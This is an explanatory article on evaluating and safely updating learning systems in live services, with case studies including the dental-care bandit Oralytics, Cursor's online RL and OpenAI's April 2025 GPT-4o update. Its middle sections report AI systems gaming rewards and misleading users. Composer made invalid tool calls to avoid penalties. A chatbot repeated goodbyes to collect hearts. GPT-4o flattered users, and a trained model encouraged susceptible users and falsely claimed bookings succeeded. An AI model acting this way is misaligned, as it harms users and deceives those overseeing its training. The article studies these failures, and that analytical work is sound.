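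Many researchers use a normalised version, which divides each user's score by the best score possible for that user. This can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose one ranking scores 1 for each of two users, while another scores 0 for the first user and 2.5 for the second. The second ranking has the higher total. But if the best possible scores are 1 for the first user and 2.5 for the second, the normalised averages are 0.7 for the first ranking and 0.5 for the second. On the video platform, the normalised metric tended to fall on days when the live reward rose.

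Jeunen and colleagues also found that the offline metrics identified the better policy in all 20 comparisons. But the comparisons covered four kinds of reaction over five days of one experiment, and the new policy was better in every one, so a metric that always favoured the new policy would also have scored 20 out of 20. The result shows that the metrics can detect an improvement, but not that they would stop a harmful update.

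### Can a live test pick the wrong policy?

Companies usually screen candidate policies offline and leave the final decision to an A/B test. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) show in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that the A/B test can be less accurate than offline evaluation when the two policies are similar. They compared two policies 10,000 times in their own test environment, without live users. The A/B test picked the worse policy in 27.49% of the trials, while importance weighting, using only records from the old policy, did so in 9.05%.

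The reason is that an A/B test measures the two policies on different people. If the group with the old policy happens to include more people who would have responded anyway, the old policy looks better than it is. An offline estimate uses the same people for both policies, so an unusually responsive sample raises both results and hardly affects the comparison. The variance of the estimated difference is

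$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A-\hat V_B)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat V_A,\hat V_B).$$

The last term is zero in an A/B test but positive with shared records, which reduces the variance. In 20.26% of the trials, the A/B test made the wrong choice after overestimating the worse policy and underestimating the better one. The offline method did so in 3.39%.

Suppose the message service sends its new message to a random half of users, and its operators are considering raising that share to 60%. The old message succeeds with 50% of users and the new one with 56%, so the change would raise the overall success rate from 53% to 53.6%. An A/B test with 1,000 users in each group would pick the wrong policy about 39% of the time, compared with about 10% for importance weighting with 1,000 records from the current policy. Importance weighting estimates the new policy's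 success rate slightly less precisely than the A/B test does, but its error in the difference between the two policies is only about a fifth as large.

The advantage shrinks as the policies become less alike. If the candidate sent the new message to everyone, the two methods would be about equally precise. An offline estimate also misses anything that happens only after release, such as a fault in the new software. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026) conclude in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* that off-policy evaluation cannot generally replace A/B tests. They instead use importance weights to analyse A/B test results. If both groups receive the same policy, this weighted comparison can give a difference of exactly zero, while an ordinary A/B test still shows a random difference.

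Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, explains that when both policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise to the comparison but no information. Jeunen's method pools the two groups and weights each outcome by

$$\frac{\pi_B(a\mid x)-\pi_A(a\mid x)}{p\,\pi_B(a\mid x)+(1-p)\,\pi_A(a\mid x)},$$

where $p$ is the share of users who received policy B. The weight is zero if both policies choose the action equally often. In the message example, weighting all 2,000 outcomes in this way would reduce the chance of a wrong choice to about 3%. Jeunen proves that, with a suitable adjustment to the outcomes, the method never has a higher variance than the usual analysis. So far, the evidence for its practical benefit comes from simulations.

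Konishi and colleagues' method compares both policies with an imaginary one between them. In their experiments on video recommendation records, it needed half as much A/B test data as existing methods to reach the same error rate. Better analysis can therefore make live tests safer as well as cheaper, because fewer people receive the worse policy before the service reaches a decision.

### A learning algorithm in a dental health trial

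Oralytics combines a phone app with an electric toothbrush that records how people brush. Twice a day, about an hour before the person usually brushes, a learning algorithm decides whether to send a prompt encouraging good dental care. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the system with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. It ran from September 2023 to July 2024, and each patient took part for 70 days.

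The designers began with no data on how people would respond to the prompts. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, the previous study tracked the brushing of 32 people over 28 days but sent them no messages. Off-policy evaluation could not have estimated the effect of prompts from those records, so the designers compared versions of the algorithm in simulations. They also ran a pilot with ten participants in spring 2023, before the main trial, as Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues report in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024).

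The algorithm they chose is a contextual bandit based on Thompson sampling. It uses the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person opened the app the day before. The reward is the quality of brushing, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for prompting someone who has received many prompts recently. The penalty is larger if that person already brushes well. Every Sunday, the algorithm updates a single model with the data from all patients.

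Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* that Oralytics always kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so each patient could expect between 28 and 112 prompts over 140 decisions. These limits ensured that the data could be used to answer scientific questions after the trial, and they provide the overlap that off-policy evaluation needs. But they also forced the algorithm to take the action it rated worse at least a fifth of the time, however strong the evidence. A conservative bandit would explore less when the expected loss seemed too large. Oralytics could explore this much because an unnecessary prompt does little harm.

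The rules for registered trials discourage changing the algorithm during a trial, so the team decided in advance what the software should do if something failed.

| Fault | Fallback | Use during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The phone receives no new schedule of prompts | It follows the last schedule it saved | Four days, with 23 or 24 patients affected each day |
| The software cannot build a personal schedule | Each prompt has a probability of 0.5 | Three days, with one, one and five patients affected |
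| Data are missing or unreadable | The algorithm leaves them out of its update | Eight days, with one patient affected each day |

The saved schedule was the protection needed most often for large numbers of patients. Every morning, the software planned prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone could continue if it lost contact with the server. The plan used the patient's current data for that day, a rougher description of the patient for the next two weeks, and a probability of 0.5 after that.

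As a further safeguard, the team monitored for faults, which Trella and colleagues sort into red, yellow and green. Red faults harm patients' experience or the scientific value of the data, yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green faults need documenting for later analysis. One red condition was that a patient had received a prompt at every opportunity, or at none, for seven days. This threshold is fixed and has no set error probability. A patient whose prompt probability stayed at 0.8 would reach it by chance in about 4% of weeks. The team never detected a patient with an unreasonable number of assigned prompts.

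Staff also checked the number of prompts every day and found a fault that the automatic checks had missed: only a few patients had prompts scheduled on their phones. The learning algorithm was working correctly, but the program that collected its schedules had not waited long enough and had sent some patients blank ones. The team fixed the fault on the next business day. A guarantee about the algorithm's choices would not have helped, because they were not reaching the patients.

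A similar fault affected MiWaves, a trial of an app to help 122 young adults reduce their cannabis use. On the first day, the team removed some fraudulent participants without passing the change to the algorithm. Trella and colleagues report that the software then gave some participants the treatment intended for others. The team fixed this within a day. This kind of mix-up can also spoil later off-policy evaluation, because the recorded probabilities may belong to the wrong person.

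To test whether the dental algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues reran it 500 times in simulations where prompts had no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with the trial. The evidence suggested that prompts helped in the evening when people had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. Prompts did not help in the morning when people brushed well, had received more prompts and had used the app. Another apparent pattern was probably due to chance. The analysis used 72 patients because an engineering fault had spoiled the data of the other seven.

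These results show that the algorithm found some useful differences, but they don't show how much it improved dental health. All patients used the learning algorithm, so comparing it with a fixed policy would require off-policy evaluation. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) also points out that the prompt times depended on what patients had said about their habits before the trial, and stayed fixed throughout. The algorithm could learn whether to send a prompt, but it couldn't change the prompt times if they were wrong.

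### How Cursor updates a model from users' responses

The company behind the code editor Cursor updates its models much more often. It first tried this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

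$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$) and rejected far fewer.

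The company then applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits code, reads files and runs commands on a user's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, which produces billions of tokens (pieces of text) for training.
2. Software converts their responses into rewards.
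3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The company runs the new version through evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the company releases the new version.

Jackson and colleagues prefer real users because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer much better than it can reproduce the programmer. The short cycle also means that nearly all the data come from the version they are training. Data from older versions would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Unlike off-policy evaluation, Cursor's method requires giving users each new version to collect fresh data.

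In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so the precision of these results is unclear.

Their account describes no statistical guarantee of the kinds explained here. It mentions no error probability, no confidence bound that a new version must clear and no limit on losses relative to an earlier version. It also doesn't define a significant regression or explain how the company prevents errors from accumulating when it reuses the same evaluation suites across updates.

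During training, the model also learned two ways to exploit the reward. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. At first, the company discarded training examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalized. The company fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

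A confidence bound would not have caught this, because more data would only have tightened the bound around the wrong number. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and users bring equal numbers of each, so its overall success rate is 60%. If it instead makes an invalid call on every hard task, its success rate for users falls to 45%, but the remaining records, which exclude the invalid calls, show 90%.

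In the other exploit, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward stopped the model from asking them increasingly often. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

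Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but they argue that it also makes exploits harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users who want to finish their work respond badly when the model doesn't help, and their responses in effect report the exploit as a bug.

The argument is plausible for coding, where users soon notice if a task is unfinished. It is weaker if users like the harmful behaviour, as many did with the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025. The two exploits also give it only partial support. The company found the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model made edits, but the account omits how it discovered the invalid calls. The model had learned both behaviours before the company corrected them.

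### What live services use instead of a guarantee

The parts of the theory that live services use most help them measure policies. Criteo and the video platform used importance weighting, and Oralytics recorded the probability of every prompt. Services commonly compare systems with A/B tests. Cursor's check before release resembles a release test but has no stated error probability. None of these accounts describes a budget that limits exploration, a harm limit with a set error probability, or an error probability divided over all future updates.

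The services use monitoring and a return to an earlier version instead of those limits. If an update failed in MiWaves, the algorithm continued with its last working policy. Oralytics had saved schedules, and Cursor can keep the current version if a new one does badly in evaluations. These measures protect against faults that the theory usually excludes, such as a crashed server or a blank schedule. But they limit harm only after someone has detected it, unless a check catches it before release.

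The delay depends on the size of the drop. Suppose the message service checks once, after a fixed number of users, whether its success rate has fallen below 0.5. The check is designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If the rate has fallen to 0.2, the check needs about 15 users, and the service loses about five bookings in that time. If the rate has fallen to 0.49, the check needs about 15,500 users, and the service loses about 155 bookings. Monitoring is therefore good at catching large drops early, but a slight drop can do more total damage because it lasts longer.

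Frequent updates make slight declines even harder to trace. With 10,000 users a month and a new policy every five hours, each policy would serve about 70 people. The service would release more than 200 further policies before it had enough data to detect a drop of one percentage point. A company with Cursor's traffic can detect much smaller changes within one cycle if it measures the outcome that is getting worse.

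## Which harms does the measured reward miss?

Each guarantee limits a number that a service computes from its records, such as the share of users who book a check-up. Even when that limit holds, users can be harmed if the harm itself raises the measured reward, if gains for most users outweigh heavy losses for a few, or if the damage appears only after the service stops measuring.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

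On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear.

The fullest account of a harm that the reward missed is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It describes one of the company's periodic model updates, which had no formal guarantee of the kinds explained here. During training, several reward signals score the model's responses, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that score highly. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added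 fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of the release checks measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises New York Times reporting, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when A/B tests showed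 that users kept coming back.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

As with Cursor's invalid tool calls, a tighter confidence bound on the same measures would not have prevented this. Suppose some people enjoy the flattery, so the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 60% for the old version to 62% for the new one. With 1,000 ratings of each version and $\delta=0.05$, the new version would pass a release test about 23% of the time. With 10,000 ratings of each, it would pass about 90% of the time. More data make the harmful release more likely because the share of thumbs-up really has risen.

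OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when it cannot measure them well and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain even subtle updates to users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

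### What happens when a model learns from users' reactions

OpenAI published no figures for the effect of the thumbs signal, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a similar experiment at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart. They used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts found in A/B tests, which is excellent for off-policy evaluation.

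They then trained new versions of the chatbot to earn hearts, while also rewarding helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the strongest heart reward got 28% more hearts than the one without it (95% confidence interval about 19% to 37%), so it would easily have passed a test based on hearts. But its helpfulness score, as predicted by a model trained on expert ratings, fell by 16%. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Sometimes it repeatedly said goodbye while the user was still talking.

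People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye without having the good conversation first. A version with a third of the heart reward did not repeat goodbyes, and it gained 9.7% in hearts while losing only 4% of its helpfulness score. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining the heart score with other checks when deciding which versions to release.

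People's ratings favour flattery much more in some datasets than in others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable responses were in three collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable response in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For invalid moral claims, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries to capture diverse values. A service therefore has to check whether its own users' feedback rewards flattery, because it can't tell from general findings.

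### When a better average hides a loss

Suppose a new reminder raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.52 for 98% of users. For the other 2%, the rate falls to zero because their phones cannot open the booking link. The overall rate is

$$0.98\times0.52+0.02\times0=0.5096,$$

which is better than before. Among a million users, the new reminder brings 19,600 extra bookings from the large group and loses all 10,000 from the small one. With the normal approximation and $\delta=0.05$, a release test would typically approve it after about 7,300 people had received it.

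If the service recorded each user's type of phone, it could keep the old reminder for the 2% and reach an overall rate of 0.5196, but its operators would first have to suspect that the type of phone mattered.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, asks a more general question: how many individuals does a change harm, whichever group they belong to? Let $Y(0)$ be 1 if a user would book after the old reminder and 0 otherwise, and let $Y(1)$ be the same for the new one. The fraction harmed is

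$$\mathrm{FNA}=\Pr\big(Y(0)=1,\;Y(1)=0\big),$$

where FNA stands for "fraction negatively affected". A randomised trial cannot generally reveal this number, because each user receives only one of the reminders. The trial shows that about 50 in 100 users book after the old reminder and 51 in 100 after the new one. Both columns of the following table fit that result.

| How 100 users would respond | If the change harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
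|---|---|---|
| Book after either reminder | 50 | 1 |
| Book only after the old one | 0 | 49 |
| Book only after the new one | 1 | 50 |
| Book after neither | 49 | 0 |

A larger trial would measure the 50 and the 51 more precisely, but it would not show which column is right. Kallus proves that data can identify the fraction harmed only if the outcome under one of the two options is certain for practically every kind of user the change affects. This condition holds for the users with incompatible phones. None of them can book after the new reminder, so it harms exactly those who would have booked after the old one, half of that group and 1% of all users.

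For everyone else, the data give only a range. Writing $\mu_0(X)$ and $\mu_1(X)$ for the success rates of the old and new reminders among users with characteristics $X$, Kallus shows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\mu_0(X)-\mu_1(X),\,0\}\big]\;\le\;\mathrm{FNA}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\mu_0(X),\,1-\mu_1(X)\}\big],$$

and that no method can narrow this range without further assumptions. If the service knows nothing about its users, the fraction harmed by the new reminder is somewhere between 0% and 49%. If it knows their phones, the range is 1% to 48%. The upper limit hardly moves, but the lower one is now above zero, which proves that the change harms somebody.

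The same thing happened with data from a French experiment on help for the unemployed. Replacing private job counselling with public counselling would have slightly raised the average rate of re-employment. The lower limit on the fraction of people harmed was zero when Kallus left out their personal characteristics. When he included them, the limit was above zero even after he allowed for sampling error, so some people who would have found a job with private counselling would not have found one with public counselling.

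### Can a model learn to target susceptible users?

People who cannot open the booking link lower the measured reward, so breaking it down by type of phone would expose the problem. The same breakdown would not reveal harm to users who give higher ratings than before. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can harm users while raising their ratings.

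In one study, a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to simulated users. A second language model played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made highly rated responses more likely, and the cycle repeated with the new model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving proper advice to the rest, even in a version where the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

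Treating susceptible users differently from other users earns the most reward, so training on that reward favors different treatment when the model can tell them apart. Ratings broken down by group would show satisfied users in both. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the harm, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on feedback that rewarded harm.

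These experiments used only simulated feedback, which was deliberately easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users would give such feedback.

Later work on real conversations suggests that user ratings can miss harms that users haven't noticed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users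 had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, probably because many of those users said they regretted it.

These ratings don't show what the same users would have thought of a better answer, or that training on ratings caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues used a standard model of human preferences to select responses to prompts designed to invite such behaviour, and the share of harmful responses hardly changed. But the means of targeting users are already common. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measures manipulation aimed at vulnerable users in models from several developers.

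### Harm that appears after the measurement ends

A frightening reminder might get more people to book this year and fewer to return next year. The service cannot wait a year before every decision, so it needs a short-term measure, or proxy, that predicts the later outcome. Online platforms have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms' experiments typically last three days to three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

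The simplest proxy is the short-term effect on the same measure. A more elaborate one, the surrogate index, uses past data to predict the long-term outcome $Y$ from short-term results $S$ and user characteristics $X$. The predicted long-term value of option $a$ is then

$$\hat V_{\text{long}}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(S,X)\mid a\big],\qquad h(s,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x\big],$$

where $h$ comes from the past data.

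Suppose that in past years 60% of people who booked a check-up came back the next year, compared with 30% of those who did not book. The old reminder, with a success rate of 0.50, has a predicted long-term value of 0.45. The frightening one has a success rate of 0.56, so its predicted value is

$$0.56\times0.6+0.44\times0.3=0.468.$$

But if the fright reduces the return rates to 50% and 25%, the true value falls to 0.39, even though the proxy predicts an improvement.

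*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind such a prediction. First, no unrecorded factor influences both which option users receive and how they respond, which random assignment ensures. Second, the option affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term results. Third, the link between short-term and long-term results is the same in the experiment as in the past data. The frightening reminder violates the second and third assumptions because it changes who comes back even among people who made the same choice this year.

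The confidence interval doesn't reveal the error. Each user's predicted value is either 0.6 or 0.3, which varies much less than an actual outcome of 1 or 0, so the interval for the proxy would be only about 30% as wide as one for the true outcome. It would also be centered on a number with the wrong sign. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop had seen in practice that intervals from such predictions are often far too narrow, because they leave out any error in the assumptions.

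The experts thought that short-term gains rarely become long-term losses. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. But Facebook saw a clear reversal when it removed several measures of quality, including one that penalised clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active by most metrics after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube found the opposite pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

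The evidence that reversals are rare is limited because companies have few long-term results for ordinary or harmful changes. They usually stop a test early if the results look very bad, and they reserve long tests for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. For an online learner, even that experiment would measure the effect of a changing series of policies, not of any single update.

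A learner can also make a proxy unreliable by optimizing for it. One expert described how a company might find that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Short-term activity would rise without the interest it used to reflect. The same thing happened with hearts on Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but the trained chatbot then collected hearts by saying goodbye.

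Measuring for longer does not help if the long-term outcome is also the wrong one to measure. Platforms mostly want to predict business results, such as how many people will still use the service in six months. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. A user who has come to depend on flattery may return every day, so a longer test of return rates could have favoured the April update even more.

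### Can a service add a constraint for every harm?

Designers can keep the reward and add a separate limit for each harm and each group of users. Seldonian constraints and the guardrails in SNPL work this way. Requiring a success rate of at least 0.45 on every type of phone would have stopped the reminder with the broken link.

Setting a separate requirement for a small group means that good updates need more evidence. Suppose a new reminder works for 52% of users in every group, and the service requires a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 45% on the success rate in a group that makes up 2% of its users. To have a 90% chance of passing, the service needs results from about 440 members of that group, so it must send the reminder to about 22,000 people. If the rule allowed no loss from the old rate of 50%, the service would have to send the reminder to about 270,000 people.

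With many groups, the service does not have to divide $\delta$ among them, because a policy that harms a group is approved only if it passes that group's test. But a good policy has to pass every test. With 50 groups of equal size, it needs about 52,000 recipients to have the same 90% chance of approval. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and a separate limit for each would require about 1.5 million recipients. The service must also know which group each user belongs to, and it may have no record of traits such as gullibility.

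A single limit on the fraction of people harmed might replace all these groups. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) develops treatment policies with such a limit, using either extra assumptions that identify the fraction or bounds on it. The bounds can be too wide to use. For example, if a new reminder is identical to the old one and both succeed half the time, the data still allow for harm to 50% of users, so a 5% limit on the worst case would reject the new reminder.

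Harm is easier to control when the records contain it directly, such as a complaint or an injury. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) notes that its method can then control the harm with a stated level of confidence. For a chatbot, someone first has to decide what counts as harm and recognise it in a conversation. Williams and colleagues tried this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. When a ticket-booking system failed, the chatbot trained without this filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The chatbot trained with the filter didn't learn to lie this way, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard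 tests.

Developers also have to set a constraint before the harm occurs. Nobody at Meta had set a limit on goodbyes. OpenAI's published principles for the model already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. The only warning before the April release came from testers who thought the model felt wrong but had no measurements to support their view. Letting such doubts block a release, as OpenAI has promised, could catch harms that nobody has yet defined. But no one can attach an error probability to a tester's impression, and testers would have little time to form impressions at Cursor's pace of an update every five hours.

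## What if users change, leave or suffer lasting harm?

Even if a service measured every harm that mattered, its guarantees would still depend on how its users behave over time. Most of the proofs assume stationarity, meaning that the way users respond doesn't change. They also tend to assume that users stay, that a message to one user does not affect another, and that later successes can make up for earlier failures. But real users lose interest, unsubscribe and compete for the same appointments, and some mistakes do irreparable harm.

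### How old logs mislead when responses drift

Suppose the message service has sent a new reminder to a random tenth of its 10,000 monthly users for a year. The new reminder succeeded with 60% of them in the first month, while it was a novelty, but its success rate has fallen by one percentage point a month and is now 49%. The old reminder has stayed at 50%. The importance-weighted estimate for the year is 54.5%, and with 120,000 records the 95% lower bound is about 53%. The new reminder easily passes the release test, then succeeds with only 48% of users in the following month. More data would not have prevented this, because ten times as many users would have raised the lower bound to 54%.

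The service could use only the last month's records, but the estimate would still be a month out of date, and its margin would be more than three times as wide. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) treats evaluation as forecasting instead. Its method computes a separate off-policy estimate for each past period, fits a time-series model to these estimates and uses it to predict the next one. In the example, a straight line through the twelve monthly estimates correctly predicts 48%.

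If each month has the same number of users, a straight-line forecast for the next month needs about 4.5 times as many records as the yearly average to reach the same margin of error. A forecast for six months ahead needs about twelve times as many.

To check whether drift matters in practice, Thomas and colleagues examined three years of records from a company's website. Orders per visit differed significantly between the first 500 days and the next 500. They then used records from three companies to compare forecasting with the usual method of averaging past estimates. Forecasting halved the typical error where responses had changed a lot, reduced it by about 14% where they had changed mildly, and made no difference where they had hardly changed. The true values were unknown, so they measured error as the distance to the next estimate, which was itself noisy. The method also doesn't provide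 the confidence bound that a release test requires.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, supply one. If $k$ is the last recorded period and $V_{k+m}(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in a period $m$ steps later, their algorithm, SPIN, aims for

$$\Pr\big(V_{k+m}(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge V_{k+m}(\pi_0)\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

SPIN has to forecast the old policy as well as the new one, because the old policy's future performance is also unknown. It works as follows:

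1. It chooses a candidate from one part of the records and keeps the rest for the test.
2. For both policies, it estimates the performance in each past period and fits a curve made up of regular waves.
3. It measures how far each estimate lies from the curve, randomly flips the signs of these errors to create alternative histories, and refits the curve to each. The spread of the resulting forecasts gives a confidence interval.
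4. It releases the candidate only if the lower bound of its forecast is above the upper bound of the old policy's forecast. Each bound has an error probability of $\delta/2$.

An ordinary release test in effect fits a horizontal line to each policy's performance over time. SPIN allows other shapes, but it still assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth curve of the chosen kind and that the service's own actions do not cause the changes. Its confidence intervals reach the promised level only as the number of past periods grows.

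Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method released a policy worse than the old one. The allowed rate was 5%.

| Speed of change | Release test that ignores drift | SPIN | Forecast without a release test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
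| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test did worst when users changed slowly. Fast changes made the estimates so variable that the test usually kept the old policy, but under slow changes the estimates were steady enough for it to release a new one. A service therefore can't ignore gradual drift. SPIN stayed near the allowed rate, though it slightly exceeded it when users changed faster. When nothing changed, SPIN improved on the old policy less than the ordinary test did.

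Some changes repeat, such as a fall in bookings every December. Shimizu, Kawamura and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use such patterns by giving more weight to past records from similar times. Each record's usual importance weight is multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}[\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')]}{p(\phi(t'))},$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the record, $t'$ is the future time of interest, $\phi$ assigns each time to a category such as a month or weekday, and $p$ is the share of records in that category. To predict next December from a year of evenly spread records, the service would give December's records twelve times their usual weight and all others zero. A model of users' responses then adjusts for differences between the two Decembers. If the model misses such a difference, for instance because a reminder is steadily losing its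 appeal, the forecast is biased.

In a test on records from the video app Kuaishou, Shimizu and colleagues trained policies on one month and evaluated them on the next. Their method averaged a score of 1.67, compared with 1.48 for the best existing method. The scores were off-policy estimates and varied considerably between the ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.31. In simulations where the time categories explained little of the change, the method did no better than ordinary estimates.

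### When the learner changes its users

Forecasts of this kind assume that the service cannot influence how users change. Suppose instead that a pushy reminder succeeds with 56% of users at first, but each month of using it makes people 2% less responsive to every reminder, including the old one. After a year, the pushy reminder would succeed with 44% of users and the old one with only 39%.

Every monthly A/B test would correctly show that the pushy reminder works better than the old one. But after two years, the service would have less than 90% of the bookings it would have had without the pushy reminder. A conservative bandit that kept re-estimating the baseline from current users would not detect this loss, because the learner's own actions would have lowered the baseline it had to meet.

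The same problem affects a bound computed from old records. Importance weights correct for differences in how often the old and new policies send each message, but the records cover only people whose habits formed under the old policy, so they provide no direct evidence of how those people will respond after a year of the new one.

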